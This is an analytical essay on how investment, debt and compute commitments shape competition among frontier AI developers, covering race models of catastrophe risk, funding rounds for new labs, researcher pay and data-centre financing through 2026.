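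Gan took the 18 months and the 75% for the racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. Gan then used the model to calculate how strong the labs' incentives would have to be for them to choose that share.

In Gan's model, a lab delays another month only if doing so reduces danger by a required amount, called the hurdle. The hurdle is N × r + κ(N−1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of κ, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, measured in cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger. Discounting adds 0.25 points, the contest for the prize adds 7.5, and the other 0.5 arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates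 for the other two. Under the common rule, only the 0.25 from discounting remains.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the prize drives the race, because the contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If labs first start counting all the danger they create, the risk drops to 33% with the contest still running, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the causes amplify each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is easier to tempt with a prize.

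The answer also depends a lot on how dangerous full-speed development is. If the risk of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, or 44% on average. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for other labs are enough to push the labs past a 50% research share without any contest. Someone who thinks the danger is small therefore doesn't need a large prize to explain fast development. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%, although those estimates did not assume full-speed development.

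In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race considerably faster. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the race takes 27.7 months with a 53% risk of catastrophe. With four, each puts in 95%, the most the model allows, and the race takes 14.6 months with an 81% risk. Each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool. Gan also assumes that each lab's share of the danger shrinks as labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows beyond three, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

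If one lab alone drops to the common-rule share, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, but the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Their slowdown fits the claim by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. However, Gan finds that small acts of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is modest.

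Capital hardly appears in Gan's model, which assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever investors do. The closest thing to a cost of capital is the discount rate, which Gan sets at 3% a year. If investors demanded 9% instead, the hurdle would rise from about 8.3% to 9.8% a month, and the labs would hurry more because delay would reduce the present value of the reward by more. Cheap capital would therefore make them slightly more patient, contrary to what one might expect. This effect is small compared with that of competition between the labs, and in 2026 there was little sign that investors were accepting low returns. Cheap capital could have a much larger effect by adding labs or by making computing power grow faster than Gan assumes.

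### What cheaper computing power does to safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) deals with money more directly. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves the odds of winning but can make an AI system harder to keep safe. Cheaper computing lets developers buy more of both, so its effect on risk depends on whether performance or safety grows faster.

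Whether more computing power makes a developer safer depends on three rates. Safety rises with the computing spent on it at a rate α, performance rises with the computing spent on it at a rate β, and each improvement in performance makes safety harder at a rate θ. If a developer multiplies all its computing by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α−θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the computing spent on safety or performance doubles what it produces. Doubling all computing then improves the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16% if θ is 1.5. If θ is 1, the odds stay the same, as in the first version of the toy race.

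When competitors are identical, making computing more expensive improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Whether it is depends largely on engineering. If powerful models are much harder to control than weak ones, abundant money is dangerous even when it reaches every developer equally and attracts no newcomers. If safety methods improve with scale about as well as capabilities do, scarce money could be more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with computing power on some benchmarks, but acknowledge that far less research exists on this than on performance.

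The effect of money on safety also depends on who receives it. A small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, because the developer spends some of it on competing. A very large subsidy improves safety. Once the others can no longer keep up, the favoured developer can turn its attention to safety, and the probability of disaster falls towards zero. When safety gets much harder to achieve as performance increases, helping a weaker competitor catch up makes things less safe, because evenly matched developers put less effort into safety. Even favouring the more careful developer can reduce safety, unless it is much more careful than its rivals.

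In 2026, investors concentrated their money in two leading start-ups rather than one, while Google and Meta could fund themselves. This is closer to the dangerous case, where several developers can afford to compete, than to the safe one. The model also assumes that no developer enters or leaves the race, so it can't show what happens when cheap computing attracts new ones.

### When rivals hold back without an agreement

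In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race between two firms can end in mutual restraint without a regulator. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed, and can respond to what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm at full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

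Firms restrain themselves by "pacing". A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may go somewhat beyond what is safe, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other and exactly at the safety limit advance together, no faster than safety does.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced side by side, and safety advances at half their top speed. If they pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better by pacing together when that risk is above 5% a year, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome of the two when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risks, both are stable, and the firms may race simply because each expects the other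 to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it can't rule out a race even when it nearly keeps up with the firms.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Large private budgets might make that easier, but the model doesn't include budgets, and development in it is free. As in Gan's model, patience (a lower discount rate) favours pacing. In both models, a disaster only takes away future profits, so AGI never has a negative value for the firms, and patience always gives them more reason to protect those profits.

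### What each view of capital has to assume

For capital to accelerate racing, it must do more than enlarge every budget in proportion. It could bring in new labs good enough to threaten the leaders, although in the toy race this has a large effect only if there were few serious competitors beforehand. Otherwise, safety must get harder quickly as models grow, or the field must be so crowded that developers would privately prefer AGI to arrive later. Debt could also force developers to hurry, but these models don't include it.

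If the expected prize drives the race instead, arriving first must be worth much more than arriving second. A large market for AI isn't enough, because in Gan's model developers have no reason to hurry if the prize doesn't depend on when they arrive. This explanation also requires the prize to be independent of finance. That is doubtful for start-ups, since a developer in the lead can raise money more cheaply, and the next funding round is part of the prize.

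Few people hold the view that plentiful capital dampens racing, but theory gives it some support, provided that either there are few developers and AGI is worth having for them, or one developer is so rich that the others give up. Neither condition obviously held in 2026. The most intuitive argument for the view is that cash relieves the pressure to survive. The models of Gan, Jensen and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh don't test this argument, because no lab in them can run out of money.

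## Large funding rounds and the entry of new developers

In most race models, an extra lab matters only if it has a real chance of winning, so raising a billion dollars doesn't automatically make a start-up a competitor in the race. For its funding to intensify the race, investors must back a well-known team before it has a product, and the team must then rent chips and hire researchers away from established companies. Its models must then become good enough to threaten those companies, which must respond by paying more to keep their staff, publishing less or releasing sooner. From 2023 to 2026, many start-ups raised money, rented chips and hired researchers, but few built models good enough to threaten established companies.

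### Funding a team before it has a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024, and within three months it had raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion and had no revenue, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which also counted 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn. That is over $200 million raised per person, or over $100 million if only half of the staff are listed there.

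The chipmaker Nvidia then bought a stake in SSI for a reported $5 billion. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI's first model was near, but none had appeared by early December.

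Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three others in August 2026 to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of its 43 staff. He said that it was already running experiments on the scale of much larger organizations. Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the investors, so Dean's former employer will profit if Discovery Loop succeeds.

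### From money to a first model

The table covers nine entrants from founding to outcome. The amounts for SSI and Discovery Loop are those given above, and most of the others come from company announcements and press reports. Some amounts are minimums because the companies have raised more since.

| Developer and founding date | Raised ($ billion) | Time to first model | Distance from the frontier | Status in December 2026 |
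| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, March 2023 | about 42, some of it debt | 8 months | third in 2024, still a frontier developer | part of SpaceX |
| Mistral, April 2023 | about 3 by late 2025, more in 2026 | 5 months | close in early 2024, behind since | independent |
| Reflection AI, 2024 | at least 2 | about 2½ years | behind the best American and Chinese models | independent, valued at 25 |
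| SSI, June 2024 | 7, plus a reported 5 from Nvidia | none after 30 months | unknown | independent, no revenue |
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | at least 2 | 17 months | behind, by its own account | independent |
| Project Prometheus, 2025 | at least 12 | no frontier model | unknown | working on industrial uses |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence, late 2025 | about 1 | no frontier model | unknown | research stage |
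| Ineffable Intelligence, late 2025 | about 1.1 | no frontier model | unknown | research stage |
| Discovery Loop, August 2026 | 1.2 | none announced | unknown | sharing early results with a few companies |

xAI is the best evidence that money can buy a place at the frontier. Its Grok-2 model ranked third in the world 17 months after Elon Musk founded the company, on a leaderboard where users compare two answers and pick the better one. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

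xAI's large funding rounds helped it stay at the frontier more than they helped it get there. It closed its $6 billion round in May 2024, less than three months before it released Grok-2. Its Memphis data centre, Colossus, started training models only in July 2024, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk said that xAI had trained Grok-2 on chips rented from Oracle. In 2025 the company, which by then included the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Few start-ups could lose that much for long without outside money, although Musk might have found the money elsewhere.

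Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also took 17 months to produce a model, Inkling, but ended up further behind the leader. The company's *Inkling* (2026) says that it is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". In a web-design test with human judges, Inkling scored 1257, compared with 1333 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. If the scores work like chess ratings, as such scores usually do, judges would prefer Sonnet's design about 61% of the time. Grok-2 trailed the leader of its day by 50 points, which corresponds to 57%. The web-design test may overstate Inkling's ability, though, since it puts OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol only three points ahead of it.

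Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, released its first model, Beam, to selected users in October 2026. By Reflection's own figures, Beam scored 80.1 on a test of command-line tasks and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Reflection plans to make Beam's weights free to download. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* that free models still trailed models such as Claude Fable 5.1. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, has compared advanced models to rocket ships that take time to build (Olson, 2026, *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up*).

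Beam also gives some idea of what it costs to get this close. Reflection ran the first stage of training for just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500. Together, the two stages took about 11 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $56 million at an assumed rent of $5 an hour. That is less than 1% of the $7.3 billion in computing contracts that Reflection signed that summer. The estimate leaves out salaries, earlier prototypes and failed experiments, which could easily cost more than the final training. Reflection probably needs the rest of the capacity for larger models and customers. The biggest of those contracts, at $6.3 billion, is with SpaceX, so much of what investors give Reflection may end up with an established rival.

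In February 2024, ten months after its founding, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large, which it ranked second to GPT-4 among models that developers could buy access to. Mistral had raised about half a billion dollars by then. Two years later, Reflection had raised several times as much but didn't get as close to the frontier, which suggests that getting there had become more expensive.

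The remaining start-ups may not be in the same race. Project Prometheus, led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, works on industrial uses of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. None of these companies has to match OpenAI's next release. They would become serious rivals if their methods worked better than the usual ones, but outsiders can't yet tell whether they do.

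### Labs that ended up inside larger companies

Inflection AI did not last, despite having money and a good model. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it with two others in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training computation. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and much of his staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

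Amazon did something similar that June with Adept, a start-up that had raised about $415 million to build AI that operates other software. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team, and licensed its technology. Adept said its original plan would have required too much attention to raising money. In August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired its two founders, who had left Google to start it.

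In each of these cases, investors had funded a team that ended up at a large company. All three deals happened in 2024, when venture capital was scarcer than in the following two years. None of the entrants in the table has had the same outcome, unless one counts xAI, which merged with another of Musk's companies. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and SSI refused.

This is some evidence that abundant capital keeps would-be rivals in business, but not strong evidence, because most of the newer labs are still young. Inflection was about two years old when Microsoft hired its team, and Thinking Machines won't reach that age until February 2027.

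### Bidding for researchers

Money can also intensify competition without producing any new frontier developer, because start-ups and established companies want the same few hundred people. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an essay from mid-2025, describes pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and, for a few people, seemingly billions. (Sequoia is an investor in SSI, whose main asset is its researchers, so it had an interest in the view that talent matters most.)

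Meta made the most famous job offers to AI researchers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher accepted an offer from Meta of about $250 million over four years. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work.

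These sums are less strange when compared with spending on chips. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes that computing 1% more productive saves $200 million a year. Larger computing budgets therefore raise what companies will pay good researchers, even if no new company is trying to hire them.

Established companies also hired people from the start-ups. Meta hired Daniel Gross, one of SSI's founders, in 2025, and later hired a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Two other Thinking Machines co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Kyle Kosic, an engineer, left OpenAI for xAI in 2023, returned to OpenAI in 2024, and moved to Project Prometheus in 2026.

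It is hard to say whether this movement speeds up the race. Researchers who change employers don't add to the total number of researchers, and a team that loses its leaders probably slows down for a while. But researchers take methods with them, which keeps the companies closer together, and a close race can be less safe in the model of Jensen and colleagues.

Speculative capital doesn't fully explain researchers' high pay, because Meta could fund its offers from advertising profits. But start-ups offered researchers other jobs, with shares that might multiply in value, and employers that wanted to keep their researchers had to take that into account.

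### Whether entrants made the established companies hurry

OpenAI released seven updates in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra noted that it repeatedly released them soon after losing first place on the leaderboard, for instance after Google overtook it in early August 2024. The price of generating a given amount of text with OpenAI's models fell by 92% over the same 20 months, and competition seemed close to the textbook case in which sellers undercut each other until price barely covers cost.

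This is good evidence that OpenAI reacted to rivals, but Google was hardly a new entrant, and it didn't depend on venture capital. A lab that never comes close to leading wouldn't cause this reaction. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but a hedge fund had financed DeepSeek.

The case that new entrants made existing developers more secretive is weaker still. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training methods in March 2023, citing competition as one of its reasons. Musk founded xAI that same month, and most of the other start-ups in the table did not yet exist. SSI has since been secretive in a different way, keeping its research confidential and releasing nothing that rivals could examine. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such secrecy could make rivals less willing to hold back.

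### More racers or fewer

The usual evidence that the field expanded is a count by Korinek and Vipra. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 clearly led every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that outscored the original GPT-4.

That count measures how many labs had caught up with the original GPT-4, which was by then 20 months old. GPT-4 scored 1186 on the leaderboard and the leading model 1340. By the leaderboard's formula, a lab could be one of the 16 even if users would have preferred the leading model to its own about 71% of the time. The top four labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic) were much closer to each other, and users would have preferred the leader's model to the fourth lab's only 58% of the time.

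A stricter count of frontier developers hardly changed in two years. Sequoia Capital named five "finalists" by mid-2024: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. The investors' essay from July 2026 counted the same five as credible American frontier developers, with SpaceX in xAI's place. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, were close enough behind to bring the total to about eight. Reflection, Thinking Machines and Mistral were further back, though all three might have made a list as generous as the one from 2024.

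Investors spread their money more widely towards the end of the period, according to International Business Times' *10 Rising AI Companies to Watch in 2027* (2026), but much of it went to companies that sell coding agents, customer service or robot software. The seven entrants in the table other than xAI and Mistral had raised at least $31 billion in total since their founding, while OpenAI and Anthropic announced about $347 billion in 2026 alone.

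Capital therefore seems to have concentrated at the frontier and made it more expensive to reach, at least in the United States. Korinek and Vipra had expected economies of scale to push the market in this direction, since a company with more customers can spread the cost of a model over more sales. Even if three more entrants had caught up, the risk of catastrophe might have risen only slightly. In the toy race, it rises from 28.6% with five labs to 30.4% with eight.

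But the choice between more racers and fewer leaves out the start-ups that were already ahead. Anthropic, which entered in 2021, could not have paid for its models from sales in 2023 or 2024, and neither could OpenAI or xAI. Of the five American frontier developers, only Google and Meta could have continued without outside money. If the other three had dropped out, the toy model of the race would have had two labs and a 20% risk. On this view, capital did increase the number of racers, mostly by keeping early start-ups in the race. It is less clear how much of that capital was speculative, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied a good deal of it and had their own reasons to invest.

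## Data centres built on debt and long-term purchase commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stayed in the race by selling shares, which left them with nothing to repay. But builders borrow much of the cost of the data centres that run these companies' models, and lenders provide the money because an AI developer or a cloud company has promised years of payments. Those payments are due whether or not a new model is ready, so they are more likely than share sales to make developers rush.

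### How borrowed money builds a data centre

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes the usual arrangement for financing a data centre in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The future user signs a long lease or a take-or-pay contract, under which it pays for capacity whether it uses it or not. A separate company, set up only for that project, borrows against the promised payments and builds the data centre. Investors put some equity into this company, and the user often takes a minority stake. The user's payments repay the lenders, many of which are insurers or private credit funds (funds that lend directly to companies).

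The user avoids a large upfront bill, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet because the separate company is the borrower. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", since the user must keep paying much as it would on its own loan. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the leases that five of the largest technology companies had signed but not yet begun at 113% of the companies' adjusted debt.

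Meta used this structure in October 2025 for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%. Morgan Stanley raised about $2.5 billion in equity and more than $27 billion in debt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025), so debt supplied more than 90% of the money. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought over $3 billion of the bonds.

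Arpu's *Why Is Meta Selling Its AI Factories Before They're Even Built?* gives the bonds' yield as 6.58%. At that rate, interest on $27 billion is about $1.8 billion a year. Repaying it in equal instalments over 20 years would take about $2.5 billion a year, including interest.

However, Meta says its leases run for four years with options to extend, so it has not promised to stay for 20 years. Bisnow, a property news site, says leases of this kind typically run for at least ten. The blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, describes five four-year periods starting in June 2029. Meta pays full rent even if construction is late, though it receives credits later, and it covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

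To reassure the lenders, Meta also guaranteed the value of the campus for 16 years. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, it owes the joint venture up to $28 billion, which it doesn't record as a liability. The cap is slightly more than the debt, so the lenders are relying mostly on Meta's credit. Meta would most want to leave in a slump, when the payment would be largest.

Even so, the $2.5 billion yearly payment on Hyperion's buildings is only about 2% of the $116 billion that Meta's operations brought in during 2025. The chips are a bigger burden. Hyperion's $27 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that the building is a quarter of a data centre's cost and computing equipment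 the rest. By that rule, filling Hyperion would cost roughly another $80 billion. Shaping Tomorrow gives AI hardware a useful life of four to six years. If Hyperion's chips lasted five years, they would lose about $16 billion of value a year, more than six times the payment on the buildings.

### A company that borrows against chips

CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to AI developers, has no advertising business to fund its spending. It borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024, using chips as part of the collateral. In the first nine months of 2025, its interest expense was $841 million, or 24% of its revenue of about $3.6 billion. In 2026 it issued another $3.7 billion of convertible bonds, and its customers had signed contracts for $99.4 billion of future business, according to Huxiu.

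CoreWeave has no frontier model, so its debts can intensify the race only through its customers, which include OpenAI and Meta. Most of its contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. When OpenAI signs one, CoreWeave can borrow against it, and OpenAI commits to fixed payments without borrowing.

### How the largest companies paid for their spending

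The next table gives capital expenditure (capex) by calendar year, in billions of dollars, for four of the largest spenders. The figures come from company filings, and the totals for 2025 and 2026 are from AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | – |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | – |
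| Microsoft | 35 | 56 | 83 | – |
| Meta | 27 | 37 | 70 | – |
| Total capex (rounded separately) | 147 | 228 | 376 | 497 |
| Cash from operations | 360 | 458 | 580 | – |
| Capex as a share of that cash | 41% | 50% | 65% | – |

The four companies spent $202 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, their total for the year would reach about $700 billion, nearly five times the 2023 figure. Their filings don't separate AI from other spending, and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

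Until the end of 2025, the companies as a group could have paid for all their capex with cash from operations. They borrowed partly because they were also funding dividends and share buybacks. It is impossible to tell exactly how much of the capex was paid for with debt, but the amounts borrowed set rough limits on the share. Bond sales by these four companies and Oracle topped $100 billion in 2025, more than three times the average of the previous five years, according to finance researchers Eufinger and Sakasai. That would have paid for about a quarter of the five companies' capex if none of it had replaced older debt.

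Borrowing grew much faster in 2026. Amazon raised about $54 billion from bonds in March, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). The five companies' share of investment-grade corporate bonds issued worldwide rose from about 0.5% in 2024 to nearly 10%, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026). Morgan Stanley counted nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt issued across all types of borrowers by the end of May and expected about $570 billion for the year, according to Zawya (2026).

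Meta then planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to Hoffman's *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (2026), but it put only about $35 billion of this on sale in October. According to Meta, this was made up of $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and an issue of preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares. The other $60 billion would come from non-voting shares, but Meta had not agreed terms for those or planned to sell any before 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026).

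Even the smaller sum is half of Meta's capex for 2025. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) called the plan the largest equity raise in Meta's history. The plan also makes Meta a less useful example of a developer that pays for the AI race out of its own profits, a description that fitted it well in 2023 and 2024 but less well by late 2026.

### From fixed payments to frequent releases

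The argument that commitments cause racing starts from the fact that a developer promises to pay for computing years ahead, while its customers promise very little. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases in June 2026, while Anthropic's own commitments came to $900.9 billion by November. The company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

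An idle chip costs about as much as a busy one, and its owner can't save the unused hours. By the time demand recovers, newer chips may do the same work more cheaply. A developer with a large fixed bill therefore wants to keep its chips busy, and releasing a new model is one way to attract or keep customers.

A commitment to pay for chips makes an early release more profitable only if some of those chips would otherwise stand idle. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would bring in an extra $1 billion, and that serving those customers takes $500 million of computing. A developer that rents computing as it needs it would gain $500 million by releasing early. A developer with committed chips standing idle would gain the full $1 billion, because it has to pay for the chips either way. If its committed chips are already busy, it would have to rent more and would gain $500 million or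 less.

Anthropic was in the last of these positions in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which was about half of its computing bill for the quarter. Idle capacity can't explain Anthropic's releases that autumn, although its managers may have been trying to build demand for capacity that was due later.

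Commitments can also create pressure through the threat of default. A developer about to miss a payment may lose the whole company if it waits, so it has reason to release a model early even if its chips are busy. The pressure depends on how large the payments are compared with the developer's revenue and savings.

### How much revenue Anthropic's commitments require

Anthropic's compute commitments run to 2045, but about half of the $900.9 billion total falls due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion for the whole period through December 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments after those 12 months would average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. The remaining $449 billion would average about $30 billion a year from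 2031 to 2045.

Anthropic also has staff and other costs to pay, so it needs more revenue than its computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was 1.72 times its computing expense, down from 2.08 times in the second, according to Sacra, a research firm. The company made an operating loss at the lower ratio and a profit at the higher one. Applying these ratios to the commitments gives the following amounts, in billions of dollars a year:

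| | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments due | 71 | 117 |
| Revenue needed at the third-quarter ratio | 122 | 202 |
| Revenue needed at the second-quarter ratio | 147 | 244 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the first year's payments for computing. To bring in $122 billion over that year, it would have to increase sales by about 25% every quarter. Sales had just grown by 47%, so Anthropic could reach $122 billion even if its growth rate fell by almost half. For the later years, it needs about three times its current revenue.

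Missing these targets wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic quickly. If its revenue stopped growing and its non-computing costs stayed at about $5.7 billion a quarter, the third-quarter level excluding donation charges, its spending would exceed its revenue by a total of about $260 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash and credit in September and raised another $117.6 billion in November, for a total of $264 billion. This rough estimate counts unused credit as money, ignores interest and assumes that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments. But it suggests that, after the share sale, Anthropic could pay its bills for about four years without growing. Its new shareholders would be unhappy with that outcome, but they couldn't demand repayment.

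Some commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic's contract to use SpaceX's Colossus data centres costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, an investment site. OpenAI's announced plans have been even less firm. In November 2025 Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, and three months later the company reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030.

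Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. He also said that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors. The second remark suggests that the commitments are partly a result of the race as well as a cause of it.

### Whether lenders slow developers down

Lenders might restrain a developer, since they gain nothing extra from a breakthrough and lose money if the company fails. There was little sign of such restraint before 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. The funds either considered AI an ordinary risk or underestimated its risk. In March, Insurance Journal (2026) still described lenders as eager to put money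 into AI.

Lenders became more careful later that year. Between April and October, the extra interest that investors demanded on the largest technology companies' bonds rose by about 0.3 percentage points more than on similar bonds, according to The Culled Criterion. In early December, banks were struggling to sell a $3.1 billion Nvidia-backed loan for AI chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which cited Bloomberg. Such caution limits how much a developer can build, but it may not make the developer more willing to delay releasing a finished model, because a lender worried about repayment has reason to fear six months without new revenue as well as an accident.

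### Ways to fill a data centre without a new model

A developer with spare chips can cut the price of its existing models or sell discounted long-term contracts. Anthropic has offered large customers lower rates in return for minimum spending over several years. A developer can also rent out its spare chips. SpaceX rents chips in Colossus to a direct competitor, which earns it money without releasing a new version of Grok.

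These options weaken the link between fixed payments and releases while computing capacity is scarce, as it was in 2026. They would help much less in a slump, when many owners would have spare chips at once and rental prices would fall.

The timing of the spending is a stronger objection. The four companies' capex rose by 55% in 2024, when the largest technology companies were barely borrowing, so debt can't have started the build-out. The five largest spenders paid nearly $6 billion in interest in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, but they could still easily afford it. Debt pressure is more plausible for companies like CoreWeave, and for developers whose commitments exceed their revenue.

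### What happens if the lending stops

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy to be moderate, partly because the AI investment boom was only half as large, relative to the US economy, as the dot-com boom in computer equipment. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the BIS was comparing the AI boom with earlier booms that had ended in recessions. These analyses concern financial stability and don't measure whether debt makes developers release models sooner.

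Long-term purchase commitments matter for the idea that racing should ease when capital becomes scarce, because a developer still has to meet them after investors lose interest. If it can no longer sell shares to pay for them, it has to get the money from customers, and may release models faster just as funding becomes scarce. Anthropic's savings would protect it from this for some time. A developer with less cash would feel the pressure sooner, unless its suppliers let it pay later.

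Its suppliers might well agree, because a supplier that owns shares in its customer would lose both its investment and its future sales by forcing that customer into bankruptcy. In the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) counted 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promising $1.4 trillion of future revenue.

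## Investors who want influence, sales or national capacity

A chipmaker or cloud company that owns shares in an AI developer can earn money both from the shares and from what the developer buys from it, so it can accept terms that a purely financial investor would refuse. For example, investors who demand a 20% return wouldn't fund a $1 billion training run that brings in $1.15 billion a year later. But a cloud company that would also make $300 million in profit from renting out the computing for the run could accept the 15% return.

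Governments may accept low returns too, if the investment gets data centres built at home or secures access to advanced chips. Investors like these might keep a race going after ordinary investors have stopped funding it. They might also make demands that change how fast a developer works.

### Funding rounds with corporate investors

KPMG tracks venture capital rounds with at least one corporate investor. The table shows the sums of KPMG's quarterly figures, in billions of dollars.

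| Period | All venture capital | Rounds with corporate investors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 751 | 392 | 52% |
| 2022 | 529 | 265 | 50% |
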